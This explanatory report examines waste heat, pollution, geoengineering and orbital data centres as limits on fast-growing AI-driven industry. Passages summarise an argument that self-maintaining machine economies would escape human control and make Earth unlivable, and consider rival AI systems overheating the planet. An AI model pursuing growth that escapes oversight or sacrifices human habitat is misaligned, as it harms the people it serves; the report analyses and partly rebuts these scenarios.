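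The strain on water supplies would not stay local if the industry grew enough. Evaporating a kilogram of water carries away about 2.45 million joules. A 4 PW industry cooled entirely by evaporation would use about 51,000 cubic kilometres of water a year, more than all the world's rivers carry to the sea. The industry would use the rivers' entire flow at about 3 PW, before its heat caused 6 K of warming. Beyond that, it would have to use sea water or release its heat directly into the air, as some liquid-cooled data centres already do.

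### The 6.5-year countdown

Several papers from 2026 treat AI's heat as a current threat to the whole planet. They build on *planetary boundaries*, the safe limits that Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed in 2009 for nine features of the Earth, such as its climate, fresh water and ozone layer. Seven of the nine are already past their limits, according to Globaia's *A Living Planet* (2026). In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), Zhu and Zhu propose AI's heat as a tenth boundary and expect human activity to breach critical thresholds in less than 6.5 years.

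Their calculation has three steps:

1. Earth has about 0.3 °C left before it reaches 1.5 °C of warming. Warming its surface by 1 °C takes 4.76 × 10²³ joules, so the remaining allowance is 1.42 × 10²³ joules.
2. Earth absorbs 1.36 W/m² more than it radiates. Over the whole surface for a year, that comes to 2.19 × 10²² joules.
3. Dividing the allowance by the yearly gain gives 6.5 years.

The arithmetic is right, but greenhouse gases cause nearly all of the yearly gain, and AI has almost nothing to do with it. This table shows how long each heat source would take to use up the same allowance if none of its heat escaped to space.

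| Source | Heat | Time to use up the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's whole energy imbalance | 1.36 W/m² | 6.5 years |
| All human energy use | 0.04 W/m² | 225 years |
| All data centres (55 GW) | 0.0001 W/m² | 82,000 years |

In reality, the heat in the last two rows would never use it up, because a slightly warmer Earth would radiate that heat away. Zhu and Zhu call AI's heat a minor factor at present and carbon emissions the main driver. But their next equation sets the whole imbalance equal to waste heat from human activity plus waste heat from AI, minus what AI saves through efficiency. This overstates human waste heat by a factor of about 35. *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* (2026) repeats the sum and calls the entire imbalance "waste heat".

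If AI eliminated all the waste heat that people now produce, Earth's energy imbalance would fall by only 3 percent. Saving fuel would help much more because it would cut carbon dioxide emissions.

Zhu and Zhu also say that unrestrained AI could shorten the countdown to four or five years. AI's heat could do that only if it averaged 200 to 430 TW over that period, starting almost at once. That is 10 to 20 times the world's total energy use and several thousand times what data centres use now.

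Even as an estimate of climate change, 6.5 years is probably too short. It implies warming of 0.46 °C a decade, but human activity warmed Earth by about 0.27 °C a decade between 2015 and 2024. At that rate, the remaining 0.3 °C would take about 11 years. The 1.5 °C limit is a goal that governments adopted in the Paris Agreement, not a known threshold for ecosystem collapse. The risks increase with warming both below and above it.

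*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), an earlier paper in the same series, describes a scenario in which AI at first cuts waste, for example by finding better routes for cargo ships, and then grows until its own heat outweighs the savings. This sequence is possible, but the paper gives no figure for how much heat Earth can bear, so it can't show when the heat would become dangerous.

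Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries* (2026) uses the boundaries to judge investment. It suggests that some planned computing could become "stranded" if society chose to stay within environmental limits, much as oil reserves lose their value if nobody is allowed to burn them. *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (2025) considers adding data centres to World3, the computer model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. World3 combines all long-lived pollution into a single index, so it can't be used to identify which pollutant would cause trouble first.

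### Carbon dioxide overtakes the heat of the fire

Burning fossil fuels warms Earth directly and also releases carbon dioxide, which traps heat. In 2015, Xiaochun Zhang and Ken Caldeira found that the carbon dioxide from burning a batch of fuel traps more heat than the burning released after 34 days for coal, 45 for oil and 59 for natural gas. They also found that when a power station runs continuously, its carbon dioxide causes more warming than the burning fuel within three to five months.

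A simple calculation gives longer times. Burning coal releases about 95 grams of carbon dioxide for each million joules of heat. At today's concentration of about 425 parts per million, that much carbon dioxide traps 0.078 watts over the whole Earth, so it takes 148 days to trap a million joules. Natural gas releases 56 grams per million joules, so its carbon dioxide takes about 250 days. The times should be the same for a single fire and a power station, so the 34-day figure is hard to reproduce. By either estimate, the carbon dioxide takes less than a year to trap as much heat as the burning released. Over a century, the carbon dioxide from coal traps about 140 times that heat.

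How much this matters to a growing industry depends on how fast it grows, because carbon dioxide takes time to build up. Suppose energy use grew from 20 TW to 200 TW on coal alone, and half the carbon dioxide stayed in the air. The added waste heat would be 0.35 W/m² however fast the growth was.

| Energy use doubles every | Carbon dioxide released on the way | Forcing from that carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
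| 32 years | 25 trillion tonnes | 8.3 W/m² |
| 2 years | 1.6 trillion tonnes | 1.1 W/m² |
| 1 year | 0.8 trillion tonnes | 0.6 W/m² |
| 1 month | 0.07 trillion tonnes | 0.05 W/m² |

If energy use kept growing at its historical pace, carbon dioxide would warm Earth by more than 6 K before energy use had grown tenfold. Carbon dioxide would still cause more warming than waste heat if energy use doubled every year. Waste heat would cause more warming only if energy use doubled every month, and if growth then stopped at 200 TW, the warming from carbon dioxide would match it in about eight months. Waste heat would also stop as soon as the industry was switched off, while much of the carbon dioxide would stay in the air for centuries.

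Each additional tonne of carbon dioxide adds less forcing than the last, because each doubling of its concentration adds about the same amount. This is why carbon dioxide and waste heat have nearly equal effects by the time a coal-fired industry that doubles every year reaches 4 PW. Waste heat would be the main problem only if industry stopped using fossil fuel or grew extraordinarily fast.

### Smoke, mine waste and toxic chemicals

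Burning coal also releases sulphur dioxide, which damages the lungs and makes rain acidic. An industry that doubled yearly would burn 3 trillion tonnes of coal in its last year before reaching 4 PW. If that coal contained 1 percent sulphur and nobody cleaned the exhaust, it would release 60 billion tonnes of sulphur dioxide. That is about 500 times the 120 million tonnes that the Laki eruption released in Iceland in 1783. The eruption also released fluorine that poisoned livestock, and roughly a fifth of Icelanders died in the famine that followed.

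Scrubbers that remove 98 percent of the sulphur would still leave the equivalent of ten eruptions. Growth offsets the benefit of any filter. If industry grows 200-fold, filters that catch 99.5 percent of a pollutant still release as much as the original industry would have without filters. Staying clean therefore requires processes that produce hardly any of the pollutant, such as solar power.

Solar panels and power lines still need metal, and mining leaves *tailings*, the finely ground rock left after a mill removes the metal. Tailings often contain arsenic or form acid when rain reaches them. Binder's frugal solar design needs about 3.5 billion tonnes of copper for 4 PW. Mining that copper from ore with 0.5 percent copper would leave 700 billion tonnes of tailings, about as much as all the world's mines would produce in 80 years at the current rate. Ore with 0.1 percent copper would leave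 3.5 trillion tonnes.

The smaller amount, 700 billion tonnes, would cover about 23,000 square kilometres if piled 20 metres deep, a little more than the area of Slovenia. That is far less than the 100 million square kilometres of panels, and the greater danger is leakage into rivers. In 2015 a tailings dam failed near Mariana in Brazil, killing 19 people and sending mud about 650 km down the Doce river to the sea. The 700 billion tonnes would be about ten thousand times the amount that escaped there.

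Making and discarding electronics also creates waste. Eric Williams and colleagues calculated in 2002 that making a 2-gram memory chip took 72 grams of chemicals, 1.6 kg of fossil fuel and 32 kg of water. Chip-making has changed greatly since, so these figures are only a rough guide. In 2024, Peng Wang and colleagues estimated that generative AI would produce a total of 1.2 to 5 million tonnes of discarded equipment between 2020 and 2030. For comparison, the world threw away 62 million tonnes of electronics in 2022.

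The planetary-boundaries framework classifies synthetic chemicals, plastics and other new substances as *novel entities*. Linn Persson and colleagues argued in 2022 that the world had passed this boundary, because companies introduce such substances faster than anyone can test or monitor them. Chemical production had grown 50-fold since 1950. A 2023 update of the framework set the boundary at zero release of untested synthetic chemicals. That rule is sensible for regulators, but it doesn't specify a dose at which people would start to die in large numbers, so it can't be used to place chemicals on the same scale as heat.

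Sulphur hexafluoride, an insulating gas in electrical switchgear, stays in the air for about a thousand years and traps heat very strongly. Industry now leaks around 9,000 tonnes a year. At 200 times that rate, the leaks would add about 0.04 W/m² each year, reaching 1 W/m² after 25 years. This is slow compared with the 7.8 W/m² from 4 PW of waste heat, but the gas would keep trapping heat after the industry was gone.

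Toxic pollution could become deadly before heat does if industry spread faster than anyone tested the substances it released, but no one has shown that this must happen. A single long-lived poison might be enough. Capturing the pollutants or using substitutes could prevent this, at added expense.

### Could industry use up the oxygen?

Burning any common fuel uses about 80 grams of oxygen per million joules. Nachtrieb and Smith's figures for the world's coal, oil and gas come to about 639,000 exajoules. Burning all of it would use 51 trillion of the 1,200 trillion tonnes of oxygen in the air, or just over 4 percent.

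Burning the fuel would overheat people long before they noticed the loss of oxygen. Oxygen would fall from 20.9 to about 20.0 percent of the air, which a healthy person would find about as hard to breathe as the air 350 metres above sea level. If half the carbon dioxide stayed in the air, its concentration would reach about 4,200 parts per million, ten times today's, and Earth would warm by about another 10 K.

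Other uses of oxygen are smaller still. Completely rusting all 110 billion tonnes of iron in Binder's 4 PW design would use 0.004 percent of the oxygen in the air. Ordinary shale contains enough carbon to use up all of it, but industry would only burn that much shale if it intended to remove the oxygen. At 1 percent carbon, industry would have to dig up and burn a layer of rock more than 100 metres thick over all the world's land.

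The oxygen dissolved in the sea is more vulnerable than the oxygen in the air. As surface water warms, it holds less oxygen and mixes less with the water below. The oceans have lost about 2 percent of their oxygen since 1960, and fish and other sea animals could suffocate over wide areas.

### Would self-maintaining machines make the environment toxic?

Forrest Landry, a philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, a co-founder of the research programme AI Safety Camp, argue that the danger goes beyond any particular pollutant. They think a machine economy that maintained itself would gradually push the whole environment towards conditions that suit machines and kill living things. They call this *substrate-needs convergence*, the substrate being the material that the machines are made of. Ellen's essay *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?* (2023) sets out a version of the case. Its main premises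 are these:

1. The machines make and replace all their own parts, without needing people.
2. Parts and designs vary, and those whose effects on the world help them last or spread become more common. This happens whatever goals anyone gave the machines.
3. Machines need different conditions from living things. Making chips and metals takes extreme heat and poisonous chemicals, while water and oxygen corrode the finished product.
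4. No control system can detect, predict and correct all the effects that so many parts have on their surroundings.

If all four premises hold, changes that favour machines accumulate, and people eventually die out even if the machines started with good intentions. The argument depends mostly on the second premise. The same kind of selection, in this case for fast feeding, may explain why the *Paenibacillus* bacteria poisoned their own medium.

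Data centres could also offset some of their pollution by using their waste heat to help remove carbon dioxide from the air. *Recasting AI Data Centers as Engines for Carbon Removal* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models this for centres across the United States. With the cleaner electricity it assumes for 2030, centres in several states would remove more carbon dioxide than their operation causes. This result is a calculation, and nobody has built the equipment at scale.

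Cleaning up the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels takes a lot of energy. Present methods need about 6 to 10 billion joules to remove a tonne from the air. For coal, that is 60 to 95 percent of the energy released by burning the fuel that emitted the tonne. The energy the equipment uses also ends up as heat, which no machine on Earth can clean up.

Landry and Ellen argue that cleaning puts a machine at a disadvantage, so variants that skip it would spread. Binder's growth rate for an automated economy, before people consume any of its output, is 0.59 a year. If cleaning reduced a factory's growth rate by a twentieth, dirty factories would gain about 3 percent a year on clean ones. Starting from one factory in a thousand, they would take more than 200 years to become the majority. The same economy would reach 4 PW in about nine years. Its size would therefore do damage long before selection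 among factories did, unless cleaning slowed growth far more or the machines copied themselves far faster.

Selection also needs differences that pass from one generation to the next, but machines can copy a design exactly and check the copy. Owners or AI managers could also shut down a factory that broke the rules. Landry and Ellen reply that checks catch only the errors their designers thought to look for. But people need only a fairly short list of conditions, such as temperature, clean water and breathable air, to stay within limits, and a thermostat can hold a room at 20 °C whatever is cooling it.

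Harms that nobody knows to measure are harder to deal with. Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons in 1928 as safe refrigerants, and nobody realised until 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to cut them 13 years later, in 1987, and the layer is now recovering. An industry that doubled in size every year would grow about 8,000-fold in 13 years.

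## Could the heat limit be raised, or the industry moved off Earth?

Engineers could raise the heat limit, but most methods would give an industry that doubles every year only a few more years of growth. Reflecting sunlight could offset several petawatts of waste heat, but it would reduce rainfall and crop yields, and people would then depend on the reflection never stopping. Industry far from Earth would escape the limit, but all the satellites now in orbit together generate less than a millionth of the power such an industry would use.

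### Using less energy

As Balbi and Lingam point out, the time to any heat limit depends only on the logarithm of energy use, so halving the energy needed per unit of output allows industrial output to double just one more time. If energy use grows 2 percent a year, cutting the energy per unit of output tenfold delays the limit by ln 10/ln 1.02, or 116 years. If energy use doubles every year, the delay is 3.3 years.

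Savings that continue year after year work better. Suppose output doubles every year and the energy needed per unit of output halves every three years. Energy use then doubles every 18 months, and takes 11.5 years to rise from 20 TW to 4 PW instead of 7.6. By the end, factories would have to make 14 times as much per joule as they do now, whereas the best iron and aluminium plants could improve only by a factor of about two.

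Computers have far more room to improve. Google researchers Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* that the energy for a query to Google's Gemini model fell 33-fold in a year, enough to offset five doublings in use. They also note that demand for AI grew even faster. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and today's chips release many thousands of times that. Efficiency gains could postpone the heat limit by a decade or more of yearly doublings for an industry made mostly of computers, but not for one made mostly of smelters and factories.

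### Reflecting sunlight

Earth absorbs about 240 W/m² of sunlight. To cancel 8 W/m² of waste heat, it would have to absorb 8/240, or 3.3 percent, less.

| Waste heat | Effect if nobody offsets it | Cut in absorbed sunlight | Sulphur dioxide needed each year | Rough loss of rainfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 W/m² (0.66 PW) | 1 K of warming | 0.5% | 12 million tonnes | 1% |
| 8 W/m² (4 PW) | 6 K of warming | 3% | 180 million tonnes | 5% |
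| 40 W/m² (20 PW) | probably a runaway greenhouse | 17% | no realistic amount | 25% |

The sulphur dioxide would go into the stratosphere, about 20 km up, where it turns into droplets of sulphuric acid that scatter some sunlight back to space. Volcanoes have the same effect. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines released 15 to 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 1991 and cooled Earth by about half a degree for a year or so. The droplets fall out within a year or two, so someone would have to keep replacing them.

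Each extra tonne also has less effect than the one before, because the droplets merge into larger ones that scatter less light and fall faster. Ulrike Niemeier and Claudia Timmreck simulated this in 2015, and the amounts in the table come from a formula fitted to their results. Offsetting 4 PW would take about as much sulphur dioxide each year as ten Pinatubo eruptions, roughly twice what all human activity now emits. The 20 PW case is far outside the range they simulated.

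A sunshade in space would avoid the acid. It would sit about 1.5 to 2 million km from Earth in the direction of the Sun, where the gravity of the two bodies would keep it in step with Earth. In 2006 the astronomer Roger Angel designed a sunshade made of trillions of thin, transparent craft that would bend light away from Earth. A shade that blocked 1.8 percent of sunlight would weigh 20 million tonnes. At that ratio, offsetting 4 PW of heat would take 37 million tonnes, and offsetting 20 PW would take about 185 million.

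Balbi and Lingam mention moving Earth to a wider orbit as another way to reduce sunlight. A 3.3 percent cut would require moving it 2.5 million km outwards. That would take about 4 × 10³¹ joules, more than a 4 PW industry could supply in 300 million years.

### What dimmer sunlight does to rain and crops

Sunlight at the ground evaporates the water that later falls as rain. Of the 240 W/m² that Earth absorbs, the ground and sea take in about 160, so a 3.3 percent cut in sunlight removes 5.3 W/m² there. If the average temperature stays the same, the ground's exchange of infrared radiation hardly changes, so the heat carried away by evaporation and rising warm air has to fall by about the same amount. Together they carry about 100 W/m², so rainfall would drop by about 5 percent. This assumes that factories release their heat into the air. If they used it to evaporate sea water, more rain would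 fall, though not necessarily where people need it.

Simone Tilmes and colleagues reported a similar result for a related case in 2013. When climate models offset a quadrupling of carbon dioxide by dimming the Sun, global rainfall fell 4.5 percent. A quadrupling adds about as much forcing as 4 PW of waste heat. The results are similar partly by luck, since carbon dioxide reduces rainfall in ways that waste heat does not. After Pinatubo erupted, rain over land and river flow into the sea both fell sharply, although an El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, contributed.

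Plants lose light but may use the rest better, because scattered light reaches leaves that direct sunlight would leave in shade. A forest in Massachusetts photosynthesised 23 percent faster at noon on clear days in the year after the Pinatubo eruption. Crops did worse than the forest. Jonathan Proctor and colleagues studied harvests after Pinatubo and an earlier eruption in Mexico, and estimated in 2018 that the damage from lost sunlight would roughly cancel the benefit to crops from cooling. A sunshade would block some sunlight without scattering the rest, so plants would not get this partial compensation.

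Dimming also would not fully offset the heat in the places that industry warms most. If all 4 PW came from factories on land, the heat would average 27 W/m² over the land, while dimming would remove only 8 W/m² everywhere. Winds would even out much of the difference, but the oceans would still end up cooler than today and the industrial regions hotter, with the global average unchanged.

Dimming sunlight would also reduce the power supply of an industry that ran on solar panels. And a shade could offset only a limited amount of waste heat. Even if it blocked all sunlight, Earth at its present temperature could radiate only 122 PW, five doublings above 4 PW, and nothing would grow outdoors.

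### If the reflection stopped

Suppose industry was releasing 4 PW and the aircraft that delivered the sulphur stopped flying. Once the droplets had fallen out of the air, Earth would begin warming towards 6 K above its earlier temperature. Given the upper ocean's seven-year response time, it would warm by about 0.8 K in the first year and 3 K in five, compared with about 0.27 K a decade now. If industry was releasing 20 PW, losing the reflection could start a runaway greenhouse effect.

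A sunshade also carries the opposite danger of cooling Earth too much, because waste heat stops when the machines are turned off. If a war or a fault shut down the industry and left a 3.3 percent shade in place, Earth would cool by about 6 K, roughly as much as in the last ice age. A 17 percent shade would be worse. Aiko Voigt and Jochem Marotzke found in 2010 that cutting sunlight by 6 to 9 percent froze the oceans from pole to pole in their climate model. The shade's operators would need to be able to tilt it out of the way within a few years of a shutdown. Droplets are safer in this respect because they clear by themselves.

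### Letting more heat out

Lower greenhouse gas levels would let the surface radiate more heat to space. Returning carbon dioxide from 425 parts per million to the pre-industrial 280 would remove 2.2 W/m² of forcing, enough to offset 1.1 PW of waste heat. Half of all emitted carbon dioxide is now in the oceans and plants, which would release some of it again, so this would require removing about 2 trillion tonnes. At 8 billion joules a tonne, the removal would take as much energy as the world now uses in nearly 30 years, but a 4 PW industry would produce that much in under two months.

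Removing carbon dioxide from the air is the least harmful way to make room for more waste heat, because it would also undo existing warming and make the oceans less acidic. It would become harmful below the pre-industrial level. Lowering the concentration to 180 parts per million, as in the ice ages, would bring the total room for waste heat to 2.3 PW, but many crops and trees grow only about half as much at that level as they do now.

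Special surfaces offer another way to shed heat. Air is fairly transparent to infrared radiation with wavelengths between 8 and 13 micrometres, so heat in this band can escape from the ground to space. In 2014 Aaswath Raman and colleagues built a thin layered mirror that reflects 97 percent of sunlight and radiates strongly in this band. In full sun, it stayed almost 5 °C cooler than the surrounding air.

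That is a large gain for a roof, but the planet benefits mostly from the reflected sunlight, since ordinary ground already radiates well in the same band. If such a mirror replaced ground with an albedo of 0.2, about 100 W/m² more would return to space on average. Offsetting 4 PW would take 40 million square kilometres of mirrors, more than a quarter of all land, and they would compete for space with farms, forests and solar panels.

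Industry could instead heat the radiating surfaces. By a similar estimate, a black plate at 330 K (57 °C) under a clear, dry sky would send about 85 W/m² more through the transparent band than the ground does. The rest of its heat would go into the air. Clouds block the band and humid air narrows it, so these surfaces would work less well as Earth warmed and the air grew more humid.

### Heat in orbit

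A machine in space can lose heat only by radiating it, but there is plenty of room for radiators. A black surface at 330 K radiates 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 330⁴, or about 670 W/m², from each side. Shedding 1 PW would therefore take about 744,000 square kilometres of two-sided radiators, slightly less than the area of Turkey. The solar panels would need more area, 2.9 million square kilometres for 1 PW at 25 percent efficiency in constant sunlight. That is about an eighth of the area needed on land.

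The radiator area needed to cool computers in orbit depends strongly on temperature. The Next Web correctly calculates that shedding 1 megawatt takes about 1,200 square metres at 20 °C, but at 57 °C it takes about 740, a quarter of the area of the solar panels for the same power. Moving the heat from small, hot chips to those wide surfaces is harder, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave that problem for later work. Critics of orbital computing often start with the radiators, and The Next Web objects that they might weigh more than the servers they cool. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes to save weight by building the solar cells, chips and radiator into a single panel, in satellites of 16 megawatts each.

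A satellite's altitude matters as much for Earth as its radiator does. About a quarter of the heat leaving a flat, Sun-facing satellite at 650 km travels down to Earth. Since 25-percent-efficient panels absorb 4 W of sunlight for each watt of electricity, the satellite would send down about 1 W for each watt it used, nearly as much heat as panels in a desert add. The upper air would absorb some of this heat and return it to space, so the ground would warm less. Heat shields could reduce the amount further. At 36,000 km, where television satellites orbit, less than 1 percent of the heat would reach Earth. An industry using gigawatts could stay in low orbit, but one using petawatts would have to go much higher.

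### The plans so far

Google's Project Suncatcher would put the company's AI chips on satellites that fly in tight formation and exchange data by laser. The satellites would follow the line between day and night, in almost constant sunlight. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe a cluster of 81 satellites within a radius of 1 km, and estimate that this band of orbits could hold "terawatts" of computing. When they tested a chip in a proton beam, it survived 20 times the radiation dose expected over five years in orbit, though its memory began to show errors at nearly three times the five-year dose.

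Beals (2026), in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*, announced the first test in space on 1 October. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* that the satellite carries four chips and will test how they withstand vibration, radiation and extreme temperatures. Google has since ordered a launch for more of the satellites on New Glenn, a large Blue Origin rocket, according to Jewett (2026) in *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*.

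SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, wants to fly up to one million computing satellites at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 km. In January 2026 it applied for permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellite radio communications in the United States. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company's description of the system as a "first step" towards a civilisation that can use the Sun's full power. The FCC approved the plan on 25 November, as Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*. SpaceX had asked to be exempt from deployment deadlines, but it has to launch one satellite by 2033, a tenth of them by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040.

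SpaceX expects to move sooner. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors, gives 2028 as the earliest start for orbital data centers and sets a long-term goal of making a terawatt of computing hardware a year. *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (Griessel, 2026) reports that the first could fly in 2027. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) describes a computing platform for the satellites that the chipmaker NVIDIA presented on 1 December.

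*The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) lists other applicants, including the start-up Starcloud, with up to 88,000 satellites, and Blue Origin, with 51,600. According to the paper, SpaceX intends to launch 100 GW of computing a year. If satellites last five years, as Google assumes for its own, the total in orbit at that pace would level off at 500 GW. That is about nine times what all data centres use today, but only one eight-thousandth of 4 PW.

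SpaceX has also warned investors that the technology is unproven, in a list of risks quoted in Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). Companies have to publish such lists, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that the plan will fail.

Launch costs are better evidence. At a recent price of $3,600 a kilogram, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that launching a satellite like those in SpaceX's Starlink internet network costs $14,700 for each kilowatt-year of power it supplies. American data centres pay $570 to $3,000 for a kilowatt-year of electricity. At $200 a kilogram, the launch cost would fall to $810 per kilowatt-year. The researchers think prices could reach that level by about 2035 if SpaceX's new Starship rocket flew around 180 times a year. Their comparison leaves out the cost of building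 the satellites and of the spare chips needed because technicians could not replace broken ones in orbit. Orbital computing could therefore remain more expensive than computing on the ground even at $200 a kilogram.

### Launches and re-entry

Rockets leave soot, water vapour and other exhaust in the upper atmosphere, where pollution lasts much longer than near the ground. Old satellites burn up on re-entry, and their aluminium becomes fine particles of alumina, which can speed up the reactions that destroy ozone. In 2023 Daniel Murphy and colleagues found metals from spacecraft in about a tenth of the larger sulphuric acid particles they sampled in the stratosphere.

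One million satellites with five-year lives would mean 200,000 re-entries a year, or about 550 a day. If each weighed a tonne, the mass burning up would be about 16 times that of all the meteoroids that reach Earth. If a third of that mass was aluminium, it could form more than 100,000 tonnes of alumina a year. In 2025, Christopher Maloney and colleagues simulated the effects of a tenth of that amount. In their simulation, the alumina changed temperatures in parts of the middle and upper atmosphere by up to 1.5 °C and weakened the winds around the South Pole.

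SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) answers such concerns. It cites an FCC finding, based on two European Space Agency studies, that the effect of re-entering satellites is negligible compared with that of other human activities. It also quotes a 2022 US government report, which found that launches at the time reduced ozone by much less than 0.1 percent. Both findings concern far fewer satellites and rockets than SpaceX now plans. The company accepts that scientists do not fully understand what happens when satellites burn up, and promises to start small and watch for effects. The FCC considers environmental harm outside its jurisdiction, as Smith reports, so the licence does not oblige SpaceX to stop if the effects are bad.

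Launching everything from Earth looks impossible at the scale of the heat limit. The Starlink satellites in Google's comparison each weigh 575 kg and generate about 28 kW, or 20.5 kg per kilowatt. At that ratio, satellites generating 1 PW would weigh 20.5 billion tonnes, and replacing them every five years would mean launching 4.1 billion tonnes a year. At 200 tonnes per Starship, that would take 56,000 launches a day.

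The heat from the fuel would be small by comparison. A rocket of this type burns roughly 6 kg of methane for each kilogram it delivers, which releases 300 million joules. A satellite generates that much energy per kilogram in about 71 days, or 4 percent of its life. But burning the methane would emit about 68 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, almost twice what the world's fossil fuels emit now, unless industry made the methane from carbon dioxide in the air. Satellites ten times lighter would reduce all these figures tenfold but still need thousands of launches a day. Large-scale industry in space would therefore have to use material from the Moon or asteroids and recycle its old machines there.

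### Which would come first?

Industry in space starts far behind industry on Earth. SpaceX has about 10,000 satellites in orbit, and at 28 kW each they would generate 0.28 GW. Reaching 1 PW would take nearly 22 doublings, whereas energy use on Earth needs fewer than eight to reach 4 PW. To reach 1 PW by the time Earth reaches 4 PW, space industry would have to double almost three times as fast as industry on Earth.

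That might happen at first, because factories on Earth could build for space instead of waiting for space industry to copy itself. Suppose Earth's economy had reached 0.64 PW, enough for 1 K of warming, and used 5 percent of its energy for rocket fuel. By the figures above, it could launch 3.4 billion tonnes of satellites a year, with a combined power of about 160 TW. There would be enough energy for this, but the need for about 17 million launches a year might prevent it.

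A seed factory on the Moon looks more promising. The Moon has weak gravity and no air, so an electric catapult could throw material into space without fuel, and pollution there would not harm people. But nobody has refined metal on the Moon, let alone built a factory that can copy itself. A factory that started with 100 megawatts would have to double 23 times to reach 1 PW. If it doubled every year, that would take 23 years, and Earth's industry could double at most once every three years during that time if it were to stay below 4 PW.

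Robots able to run a factory off Earth unaided could also run every factory on Earth, where transport is cheap and suppliers are close by. The AI progress that would let industry leave Earth would therefore also speed up its growth here, probably sooner. Much of the new industry would also serve customers on Earth. Computing is the easiest part to move, since only data has to come back, but data centres use less than 1 percent of the world's primary energy.

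The best evidence that industry could move to space before reaching the heat limit on Earth is the speed of the past year. Google published its design in November 2025 and had chips in orbit eleven months later, and SpaceX received its licence ten months after applying. At ordinary growth rates, energy use on Earth would take more than two centuries to reach 4 PW, which would leave plenty of time to move. If industry on Earth doubled every year or two, however, it would probably reach the heat limit first, unless someone held it back while industry in space caught up.

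## Would those directing the expansion have reason to protect human habitat?

Those directing the expansion would have a reason to protect human habitat, but it might not be strong enough. If people stayed in charge, every country would want a cool planet but would want the others to make the sacrifices. A single AI system that was patient and cared slightly about people could protect them while giving up almost none of its other aims. Rival AI systems or companies might care more than that and still overheat Earth, because any of them that slowed down alone would lose power to the rest. The machines' need for cooling would be a reason to avoid a runaway greenhouse effect, but not to keep Earth cool enough for people.

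### If people stay in charge

Earth's capacity to shed heat is a *shared sink*, meaning that everyone can use it to dump waste and nobody owns it. A country that builds a power station gets all of the electricity but suffers only part of the warming. Suppose the station earns $20 billion and does $100 billion of damage worldwide, 5 percent of it to the country that built it. That country gains $15 billion overall, and the rest of the world loses $95 billion. If every country builds on that basis, they all end up worse off.

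The independent researcher Carl Shulman discusses heat, land for solar panels and metal supplies as limits on an advanced economy in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a 2024 podcast interview. The programme's introduction calls heat the hardest of Earth's limits to engineer around. Shulman imagines capturing 5 to 10 percent of the sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere, which is 10 to 20 PW, or more than a million watts per person, compared with about 2,500 now. Generating that much nuclear power could start a runaway greenhouse effect, though solar power adds less new heat.

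Shulman brought up heat quotas when the interviewer asked how income would be distributed in such an economy. He pointed out that most of Earth's natural resources lie in international waters, so countries would have to decide who may use them. If heat were the limit, they could divide the right to release it by population, roughly evenly, by past economic contribution, or by a mix of these.

The choice would matter a great deal. The table shows three ways to divide 4 PW of heat, enough for about 6 K of warming, using rough present-day figures for population and economic output.

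| Rule | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| By population | 170 TW | 690 TW | 710 TW |
| By economic output | 1,050 TW | 680 TW | 150 TW |
| Same for every country | 20 TW | 20 TW | 20 TW |

The United States would get six times as much under the second rule as under the first, and India about a fifth as much. Under the third, Tuvalu, with around 10,000 people, could use as much energy as the whole world does today.

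Selling the quotas could make a limit more popular. Shulman argues that once natural resources are the main limit on an economy, governments can auction them at the market price with little harm to output. An equal share of 4 PW is 500 kW per person. If industry paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour for the right to release that heat, each person would receive about $4,400 a year. Governments might then be tempted to sell rights to release more heat than people could bear.

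### Could quotas keep pace?

Countries have been discouragingly slow to limit carbon emissions. They signed a climate convention in June 1992 and agreed in Kyoto in December 1997 on binding limits for rich countries, but the Kyoto treaty didn't take effect until February 2005. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now about two-thirds higher than in 1992.

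If industrial power use had started at today's 20 TW when countries signed the convention and had doubled every year, it would have reached 0.64 PW, enough for 1 K of warming, six months before they adopted the Kyoto Protocol. It would have passed 4 PW in early 2000, five years before the protocol took effect.

The European Union has done better. Its market in emission permits opened in 2005, and the power stations and factories it covers now emit about half as much as they did then. But even though its members already shared a court and a parliament, the EU needed five years to get from a first discussion paper to the first trades. In five years, an industry that doubles every year grows 32-fold.

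A heat limit would be easier to accept than a carbon limit in one respect. Carbon limits require countries to give up fuel they already burn, whereas a heat cap of 0.64 PW would allow 32 times today's energy use. Infrared satellites would also almost certainly detect cheating, since a country that exceeded a 4 PW cap by 1 percent would release an extra 40 TW, twice the world's current energy use. Governments could therefore agree on a cap while it was still far above anyone's needs, provided they did so before the expansion began.

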